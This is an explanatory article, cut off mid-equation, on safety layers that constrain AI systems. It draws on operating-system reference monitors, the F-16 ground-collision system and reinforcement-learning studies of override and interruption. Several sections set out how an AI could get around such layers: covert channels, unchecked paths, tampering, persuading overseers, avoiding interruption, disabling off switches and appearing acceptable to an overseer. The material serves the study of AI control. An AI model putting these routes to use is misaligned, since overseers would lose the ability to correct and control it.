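# Safety layers that constrain an AI system, and why a capable AI might get around them

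## How an operating system restrains an application, and how the idea carries over to AI

An AI system that does more than answer questions needs a way to act, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, or steering a machine. Some safety proposals leave the AI unchanged and put separate software or hardware, called the enforcement layer, between the AI and whatever it acts on. The layer checks each attempted action against a policy, which is a statement of what the AI may and may not do, and blocks or replaces any action the policy forbids. If the layer works, nobody has to understand or trust the AI's inner workings, but a capable AI might get around it.

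Engineers have decades of experience with such layers, much of it from operating systems. Windows, Linux and macOS all run programs that the system's makers have never seen, and they are supposed to keep those programs from reading each other's data or taking over the machine. AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) defined containment as preventing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, from tampering with its surroundings without authorization, while keeping testers' observations of it reliable. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treated "AI boxing", "AI containment" and "AI confinement" as synonyms. Operating-system researchers have used the word "confinement" since the 1970s.

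### The kernel and its privileges

The core of an operating system is the kernel, a program that has full control of the machine. Applications, such as browsers, text editors and games, run within limits the kernel sets. For speed, they run directly on the processor, with no supervisor examining each instruction. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in *Mechanism*, a chapter of the textbook *Operating Systems: Three Easy Pieces*, point out that while an application occupies the processor, the kernel is not running and so cannot act.

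The solution depends on the processor hardware, which has two modes. In kernel mode, code can execute any instruction, including those that control the disk. In user mode, where applications run, the instructions that control the disk do not work. If an application tries to use one, the processor raises an exception and passes control to the kernel, which will probably kill the application. An application that needs something from the disk has to make a system call, a request for one of the few hundred services the kernel offers. It does this with a special instruction, the trap, which simultaneously switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to kernel code.

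The application cannot choose where that jump lands. Before any application runs, the kernel gives the processor a table of entry points that only code in kernel mode can change. The application supplies a number that stands for a service, not an address to jump to. If it could supply the address, it could jump to a point just past a permission check.

A timer deals with applications that never make a system call. Every few milliseconds it interrupts whatever is running and returns the processor to the kernel. Early versions of the Macintosh operating system relied instead on applications to give up the processor, so if a program got stuck in a loop, the user had to restart the machine.

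### One request to write a file

Suppose a user, X, runs a text editor and saves a document. In *Access Control*, another chapter of the same textbook, Reiher works through the permission check for a very similar case. The save can fail at several points between the editor and the disk.

1. The editor might try to drive the disk itself. The processor raises an exception and the attempt ends there. Without this barrier a program could read or overwrite the entire disk, and file permissions would mean nothing.
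2. The editor therefore makes a system call to open the file for writing. The kernel checks that the number it has received stands for a real service.
3. The kernel looks up which user the editor is running for and fetches the permissions stored with the file. If X is not on the list, the editor gets an error code. It gets the same if X may read the file but not write to it. Unix and its descendants fit the whole list into nine bits: read, write and execute, for the file's owner, for one group of users, and for everybody else.
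4. With the file open, the editor makes another system call, which gives the memory address of the text to write. The kernel has to check the address too. If the address lay in the kernel's own memory, the call would copy out data that no application should see, and kernel memory usually includes everything that every other program is holding.
5. The kernel sends the data to the disk and returns the processor to user mode.

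None of these checks concerns what the document means. If X has permission to write to a company's accounts, a program running for X can write false figures into them and still pass every check.

Checks take time, so operating systems look for cases where one decision can cover many later actions. In Reiher's example, a program gets the use of a graphics processor after an initial check and then sends it instructions directly, without further intervention by the operating system.

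Much therefore depends on what the permissions allow. The standard advice is to follow the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. A related rule is to deny everything by default and list what is allowed. If someone forgets to list a needed permission, a user will complain, whereas a forgotten prohibition might lead to a breach that nobody notices. Desktop computers often follow least privilege only loosely. The editor in the example needs one file, but it runs under X's identity and can typically open most of what X can open.

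### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a specialist panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried less about outside intruders than about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the system. The operating systems on the market had controls against accidents and errors, because their designers had assumed that nobody would attack on purpose. Similarly, a safety layer that catches an AI's mistakes may do little to stop an AI that is searching for a way around it.

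The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what is permitted. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

The monitor must always be in force. If some programs are exempt from its check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards as the monitor. It must also be tamper-proof, because a check that a program can alter gives no protection. Finally, it must be verifiable, which in Anderson's terms means small enough that people can analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody has a basis for certifying that it works in all cases.

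Anderson then applied this standard to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS III itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also open to tampering, since several teams had already broken in. Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other commercially available system, and saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit.

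The study also questioned the value of testing by attack. A "tiger team" that tries to break in can show that flaws exist, but if it finds none, the system's security remains unknown. As of 1972, every known team had succeeded.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes firmware, the software built into devices. A component is "trusted" if its failure would make the policy fail, whether or not anyone had good reason to rely on it. In the file example, the base includes the processor, the kernel and the table of entry points. The editor is outside the base, so it can be faulty or hostile without endangering files that X has no right to touch. Anderson also included the tools that build the kernel, such as the compiler that translates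 its source code, unless somebody checks their output independently.

### The confinement problem

Permission checks control who may read a piece of data, but not what a program does with data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote and owns. The program needs the data to do its work. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing the data to anyone except the customer.

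Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. A program can leave data in storage that another program can read. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, meaning an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, something not intended for communication, such as its effect on the machine's load. Total isolation would close all of these, but Lampson found it impractical because even routine input and output involve the supervisor (now called the kernel). The supervisor therefore has to be trusted, and its programmers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, the fallback is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

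With AI, legitimate channels are the hard part of the problem, because an AI that produced no output would be safe but useless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", along with a claimed consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement successfully. *The AGI Containment Problem* argued more hopefully that imperfect and less burdensome containment could still reduce the risk, and that early work on it would let developers improve their tools before they had to get containment right on the first try. These positions only partly conflict, because the first is mostly about perfectly confining a very powerful system and the second is about useful protection during development.

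Lampson also mentioned, but set aside, the danger that the program may not do its job as advertised. There seemed to be no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program itself. The customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The danger he set aside is a large part of what people fear about AI.

### The AI as the application

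When this idea is applied to AI, the AI takes the place of the application and the enforcement layer takes the place of the kernel. A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, finds the requests in that text, such as to write a file or fetch a web page, and carries them out. These requests resemble system calls and are a natural place for a check. Many of today's agents make such requests without a firm check on them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes designs in which the model, its tools and its file access all share a single domain of trust.

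A layer of this kind can fail in four ways.

There may be an unchecked path, a way to produce an effect without passing through the layer. *Access Control and Authorization*, a set of university course notes, describes "auth bypass" vulnerabilities as cases where somebody found a route to the object that avoided the check. Lampson's covert channels are also unchecked paths. Counting the paths is hard. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel checks the tool use of AI agents. Its author first claimed to have covered all of 123 paths between agent and system, but withdrew the claim after a later measurement found 59 paths, of which the kernel checked 43. Coverage was complete for the functions and tools offered to agents, but six paths through ordinary system calls were still open.

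The layer may contain a flaw, as it would if the kernel failed to check the memory address in the file example. Something may also alter the layer. For instance, an application that managed to install its own table of entry points could probably take over the machine.

There may be a policy gap, where the layer works as designed but allows a harmful outcome because the policy does not forbid it. The false accounts are an example.

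Finally, the AI may influence the people who run the layer, since they write its policy, grant exceptions and can switch it off. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists social engineering, the manipulation of people as a way into a system, among the weaknesses of AI confinement. Human attackers also trick administrators in ordinary computing, but a text editor cannot argue for wider permissions. A language model routinely produces fluent arguments, and its overseers may have to read its output to do their job.

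Under Anderson's requirements, a check that is always in force leaves no unchecked path, and a monitor that is tamper-proof and verified should have no flaws or alterations. The requirements do not address whether the policy is the right one. Anderson wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) that the mechanism "is not a model of secure computing". It is a device for containing programs while they run, and a separate model has to define what is authorized. The Air Force could separate the mechanism from the policy because it already had a policy. Documents had classifications, people had clearances, and the military had rules for matching the two. Clearances were also a major safeguard against human weakness, since the study wanted fully cleared people to write the security code. AI developers have no comparable set of rules for a monitor to enforce.

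### Resources and outcomes

The analogy is weakest here because operating-system policies concern resources such as files, memory and devices, whereas the harms people fear from AI are outcomes in the world. An operating system can look up in a table whether an application may write to a given file, but the same permitted operation can lead to a good outcome or a terrible one. For example, sending an email that closes a sale uses the same system calls as sending one that defrauds the customer.

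*On Controllability of AI* reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the "harming problem" is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine correctly, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The idea is close to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which no program can answer in all cases. If a harmful act is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm exactly when the original one finishes, so a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem. The proof covers arbitrary programs and settles little about any particular AI system, and a safety layer can always refuse what it cannot clear. An operating system's permission check doesn't need that fallback, because looking up an entry in a table always gives an answer.

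*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, contrasts traditional kernels, which control access to physical resources, with agents, which fail at what it calls the semantic boundary. There, untrusted content or a poisoned memory enters the agent's reasoning, and no single point exists at which to enforce a policy. The paper proposes a "semantic reference monitor" through which every interaction with the outside world must pass. This would restore the single point of control, but the monitor would have to judge what a message means and what will follow from it, which is much harder than controlling access to resources. A component that can do this is unlikely to be small enough for anyone to verify in the way that Anderson demanded.

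The other option is to restate the feared outcome in terms of resources. A layer much like a kernel can deny an AI any route to the payment system, so that the AI cannot itself make a fraudulent payment, but then it cannot make honest payments either. How well this works varies greatly from harm to harm. It is crude for fraud but can be nearly exact for an aircraft about to fly into the ground, because a fairly simple program can compute the danger from the aircraft's position, its motion and a map of the terrain.

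## A simple controller that can override a complex one: the F-16's ground-collision system

A controller is the program or person that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine's brakes, engines or wings. Control engineers have long faced a similar problem, since the controllers that perform best are often too complex for anyone to prove that they will never give a disastrous command. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s, pairs the complex controller with a simple one that can override it.

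The design has three parts. The main controller, which is unverified, runs the machine almost all the time. It may be a neural network, a large conventional program or a human pilot. The backup controller only has to keep the machine out of danger, so it can be simple enough to verify. The decision module monitors the machine and determines which controller's command gets through. The safety layer has to replace a bad command with a good one, because an aircraft that receives no command keeps flying toward the ground. An operating system, by contrast, can deny a request and leave everything as it was.

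*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses "run time assurance" for the wider family of methods that filter an unverified controller's commands. Some of these methods change the command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to another controller. This makes the motion smoother but takes more computation. In all of them, the safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace that controller or make it more complex without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the main controller, and do not offer run time assurance as a substitute for that confidence.

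### Permitted states and safe states

The policy in a Simplex design is a set of permitted states. A state is a list of measurements such as position and speed, and the permitted set contains every state that is not itself a violation. For a car driving toward a wall, the set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. This set is a poor guide to when the layer should step in. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is in a permitted state but is certain to crash.

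The decision module therefore uses a smaller set. The safe set contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within the permitted set forever. Call the permitted set $P$, the safe set $S$ and the current state $x$, and let $F(x,u)$ be the state at the next check if the machine carries out command $u$. The switching rule is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{main}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{main}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

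The main controller's command gets through only if it leads to a state from which the backup controller could still save the machine.

To prove that this works, suppose the machine starts in $S$. If the main controller's command gets through, the next state is in $S$, because the module has checked this. Otherwise, the backup controller acts, and the machine stays in $S$ by the definition of $S$. Every later state is therefore in $S$, which lies inside $P$. The argument holds whatever the main controller does, even if it is malicious, provided that the predictions are accurate and no command reaches the machine by another path.

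Take a vehicle that travels toward a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a backup controller that can only brake, at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

At this speed, the safe set contains every position at least 40 m from the wall. But if the decision module checks only every half second, the vehicle travels 10 m between checks. A vehicle 50 m away at one check will be 40 m away at the next, with just enough room to stop. If it is any closer than 50 m, waiting for the next check would leave too little room to stop, so the layer must act at 50 m.

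If the module instead intervened only at the 40 m limit, a check at 41 m would not trigger it. The next check would come at 31 m, and even with full braking from there, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 9.5 m/s. If the module intervened only at the edge of the permitted set, it would act at the moment of impact.

The rule depends on the command as well as the position. If the main controller commands an acceleration of 5 m/s² for the next half second, the vehicle will cover 10.6 m and reach 22.5 m/s. It will then need 50.6 m to stop, so the module has to block that command anywhere within about 61 m of the wall. At 55 m, it could let the vehicle hold its speed but not accelerate.

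All of this relies on accurate predictions. On a wet road where the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking at 40 m hits the wall at about 9 m/s, even though every check worked as designed. Engineers can add a buffer or assume the worst braking they expect. Either choice shrinks the safe set and leaves the main controller less room to operate.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance for a car approaching a wall, but this is often infeasible for more complicated machines. The decision module instead simulates the backup controller while the machine is running. It accepts a command only if the simulated recovery stays within the permitted set and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

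### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this method to the F-16 fighter, with the pilot as the main controller. It is designed to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Common causes are disorientation, distraction, and loss of consciousness in tight turns, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain.

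The system uses the aircraft's position, its motion and a model of its performance to keep predicting the path it would follow if a recovery began. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the two meet, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It gives control back once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance. Pilots trust it partly because they learn to recover in the same way.

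Timing was a large part of the design problem, because a system that took over too early would disrupt the low flying that fighter pilots have to do. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that the system should take over no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which its recovery manoeuvre would still just clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the takeover should not be a nuisance.

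Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. As it fell, the instructor radioed from another aircraft for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a layer that can take control of an aircraft is itself a hazard. For instance, if the navigation equipment failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too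 slowly.

A pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped win pilots' trust. One pilot thought that a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Auto GCAS does not meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, because it is not always active and the pilot it constrains can disable it. That is acceptable because the system protects pilots from accidents and does not have to stop a pilot who intends to crash.

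In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, announced that the Air Force would begin fielding it that autumn. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had it. The latest official count available, an undated one in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier count, in Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.

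Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum. The difference from the official count may come from that count's date or from different standards for what counts as a save. For the F-22, another fighter, *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin considered only one of them definite.

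### Simplex with learned components

In the original Simplex design, safety depends on both the backup controller and the decision module working correctly. Verifying a backup controller can be difficult for machines with complicated dynamics, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid having to verify it. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller builds a plan that starts with that command and is meant to end in a state where the machine can remain safe, such as a car parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed. The machine therefore always has a checked plan,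 even if both controllers are faulty.

With this design, the backup controller can be a neural network. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them unaided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. Mehmood and colleagues also note that a module could trivially achieve safety by rejecting every new plan. They therefore also proved that the main controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover and the other two components perform as well as possible.

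More recent work has included machine learning in the safety layer's own model of its surroundings. The F-16 carries a map of the ground, but a driverless car has to detect obstacles as it goes, and learned detectors sometimes miss them. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, added a conventional detector that uses laser range measurements. Engineers had proved that this detector finds any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. They could then calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for an obstacle that the detector is guaranteed to detect. But the safety layer could respond only by stopping the car completely, which made the car overcautious.

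*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to reduce this caution. First, when the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action would violate and requests another proposal. It overrides the learned system only if the new proposal also fails the check. Second, the safety layer may use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. Safety certification standards prohibit using unverified information this way, but the paper derives conditions under which the original guarantee provably still holds.

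The argument traces how faults spread from one function to another. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, but neither uses the other's output, so a fault in one does not spread to the other. The guarantee still covers only missed obstacles, and it holds only if engineers have correctly identified which functions can fail together.

Machine learning can therefore supply the main controller, the backup controller and some of the safety layer's information. These designs still need a written definition of the states to avoid and a check that people can trust.

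### Why the method suits an aircraft better than a general-purpose AI

Auto GCAS guards against a single hazard, and adding even one more is hard. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft has to evaluate nine manoeuvres, and a dive to avoid another aircraft may fly the jet into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that combining the two systems produces better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time. Keeping the systems separate makes each one easier to verify but requires a decision module to choose between them when both hazards are imminent. A general-purpose AI could do harm in many ways, few of which can be defined by a list of measurements.

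The second advantage is known physics. An aircraft's path over the next few seconds follows from mechanics and the shape of the terrain, so a computer can predict it well. No comparable model predicts how a person will respond to an email, or what someone will do with software that an AI has written. Without such a model, the layer cannot compute $F(x,u)$, so it cannot apply the switching rule even if everybody agrees on what counts as harm. The method is still useful for an AI whose actions have predictable effects, such as one that steers a robot arm or one that may spend money only up to a fixed limit.

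Auto GCAS also has a safe manoeuvre, pulling up, and starts it while it can still prevent a crash. The closest equivalent for a software agent is to halt it. In some ways this is easier than rescuing an aircraft, since a program can stop almost instantly. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, and halting does not recall a message it has already sent. The layer has to halt the agent before it is too late to prevent the harm, and for most harms nobody can calculate that point as they can a stopping distance.

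Finally, Auto GCAS relies on the pilot not wanting to crash, because the pilot can turn it off and it is inactive in some conditions. The mathematical guarantee does not need this assumption. Developers could withhold the off switch from an AI, but it would be harder to replace the evidence that the layer works, because that evidence comes from tests and accidents in which nobody was trying to defeat it. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal crashes of this kind. That figure would mean little for a main controller that deliberately looked for the other 2 percent, or one that learned from being overridden and changed its behaviour.

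## What learning agents do when a safety layer overrides them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one full attempt at the task). Designers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, $\gamma$, once for each step of delay.

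When a safety layer overrides an agent during training, the override becomes part of the experience the agent learns from. The agent may come to rely on the layer and behave dangerously without it. It may also learn to avoid overrides, either by acting safely or by getting around the layer. The Simplex guarantee covers all these cases, but if its assumptions fail, the outcome depends on what the agent has learned.

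### Agents that rely on the layer

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out whether agents become dependent on a safety layer. They had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found unfair comparisons, such as some that gave the new method easier starting positions than its rival or tuned only the new method's settings. When they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They therefore trained ten agents in each of 88 configurations, with a different random seed (the number that determines the chance events in a training run) for each agent.

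The agents learned three simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to balance a pendulum upright, within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical. The other two were docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. In both, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second, while the layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached.

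The docking tasks used four kinds of filter, based on two design choices. The safe set was either explicit (defined in advance) or implicit (found by simulating the backup controller). The filter either switched to the backup controller (a Simplex filter) or only adjusted the agent's command (an active set-invariance filter). The pendulum task used only an implicit Simplex filter.

There were five training configurations:

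- **Baseline:** no layer and no penalty for unsafe behaviour.
- **Baseline with punishment:** no layer, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit.
- **Layer without punishment:** the layer overrides unsafe actions, and the training data pair the action the agent chose with the reward that followed the override.
- **Layer with punishment:** the same, with a penalty each time the layer intervenes.
- **Corrected action:** the training data show the layer's action in place of the agent's own.

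Hamilton and colleagues repeated all of these experiments with two learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions chosen by the policy it is improving. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

To test for dependence, they ran each finished policy 100 times with the layer on and again with it off. An agent that had learned to rely on the layer would show a large drop in return and success rate when the layer was off. The answer was that agents sometimes become dependent. These are the success rates for PPO agents that trained with an implicit Simplex filter:

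| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the same two configurations succeeded every time with or without the layer. Within a single configuration, some seeds produced agents that depended on the layer and others did not, so dependence was partly due to chance.

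Punishing the agent for interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it, as the second row shows. Among the filters, explicit Simplex filters were the best at producing agents that performed well on their own. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the late intervention, which lets the agent explore more and gain more varied experience. The most effective configuration overall had no safety layer, only a penalty for breaking the limits. That is an option in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but if training itself has to be safe, the best choice was the layer with punishment.

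An agent can depend on a safety layer even if its success rate barely changes when the layer is off. In the 2D task with an explicit Simplex filter, PPO agents trained without punishment docked 85 percent of the time with the layer on and 83 percent with it off. But with the layer off, they broke the safety limits an average of 155 times in an attempt of about 230 steps. Agents trained with punishment broke them about once per attempt and docked 89 percent of the time. The unpunished agents had learned to dock but relied on the layer to keep them within the speed limit.

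The corrected-action configuration did worst with PPO. In the same task, the layer overrode these agents on nearly every step, and none of them ever docked. With the layer off, they failed after an average of 18 steps. One possible reason is that this kind of training data doesn't show when the agent's own choice was unsafe.

Hamilton and colleagues found that SAC agents became dependent on the layer less often, but the evidence is thin. SAC agents hardly ever docked in the 2D task with the explicit Simplex filter, partly because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. SAC agents that had never trained with the layer also got much lower returns with it off than with it on. So a drop in performance when the layer is turned off shows that the layer was helping, but not necessarily that training with it made the agent dependent on it.

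More recent work supports penalizing overrides, but not the preference for PPO. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, with a large penalty for every override. By the end of training, the SAC agents triggered no overrides in tests on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a simulated quadrotor drone. PPO failed on the pendulum. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods such as SAC make better use of rare, large penalties because they store past experience and learn from it repeatedly.

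An agent that has stopped triggering the layer may still need it when conditions change. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass in the pole-balancing task by 30 percent without retraining the agent, overrides rose from almost none to about 14 percent of steps. Every attempt still ended safely because the layer overrode the policy's unsafe actions. Haroon and colleagues also removed the penalty in their comparison runs without the layer, so those runs do not show whether the finished agents depended on the layer in Hamilton and colleagues' sense.

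A penalty for overrides gives the agent an incentive to avoid triggering the layer by any means that works. In these tasks, the layer computes danger from physical measurements that the agent cannot falsify, so the agent avoids overrides mainly by staying out of danger. If an agent could influence those measurements, the same penalty could teach it to falsify them.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions.

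"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The designers set a higher reward for carrying because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person was only trying to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed which task earned more reward.

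An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this precise, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one that people impose, the agent acts according to

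$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ measures how strongly state $s$ warrants an interruption, and $\theta$ is an upper limit on the probability of interruption. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Orseau and Armstrong then show why an agent that gets as much reward as possible may fail the definition. Imagine an agent that can stay in one room and earn 0.9 per step, or move back and forth between that room and a second one and earn 1 per step. In the second room, an operator interrupts it at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying put is worth

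$$\frac{0.9}{1 - 0.5} = 1.8.$$

Moving between the rooms would be worth 2 without interruptions but is worth less than 1.75 with them. The agent therefore does best by never entering the second room, which lets it escape the operator's control without disabling anything.

Some learning algorithms avoid this problem. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard method, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, another standard method, is not, but a simple change makes it so. They also showed that even an idealized agent, one that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This was a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

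Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extended the idea to several agents learning together, calls this description misleading. A kill switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the agent a correct reward function, in which case an agent that ignores interruptions keeps doing what people want. If the reward function is flawed, the agent keeps trying to maximize it anyway.

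### The action chosen and the action executed

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this work from interruptions to any mechanism that changes an agent's actions. It starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probabilities $\mathcal{P}_S(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to each new state, a reward function $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ and a discount factor. This model assumes that the agent always takes the action it chooses.

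The modified-action Markov decision process drops that assumption by adding $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent chooses $a$. If a layer blocks an action, the probability of executing it is zero, however often the agent chooses it.

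Because $\mathcal{P}_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model covers more than filters that check one action at a time. Before letting the agent continue, a supervisor might test how it would behave in another situation or inspect the neural network that computes its choices. The model also covers unwanted changes, such as a damaged robot arm that no longer moves as commanded.

An agent could respond to the layer in two ways that get it more reward. It could steer towards states where the layer constrains it less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. The agent could also shape its policy so that the layer does not trigger in the current state. This adversarial policy incentive might lead to harmless behaviour, such as choosing permitted actions, or to a policy that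 falsely appears acceptable to an overseer. They mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter on its actions.

Whether an agent has these incentives depends on what its learning algorithm optimizes. Three of the four algorithms they studied keep a table of values. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from executing action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next step. The algorithms differ in what they assume about that next step:

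- **Q-learning** assumes that the agent will execute the action with the highest value. Its target is $R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.
- **Virtual Sarsa** draws the next action $a'$ from the agent's own policy, whether or not the layer would allow it. Its target is $R + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$.
- **Empirical Sarsa** has the same formula, but $a'$ is the action actually executed next, after any override.

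Q-learning has neither incentive. When the layer replaces an action, the algorithm assigns the resulting reward to the replacement, so the action that the agent wanted does not lose value. Looking ahead, it assumes that the best action will be available. The equation that its values eventually satisfy is

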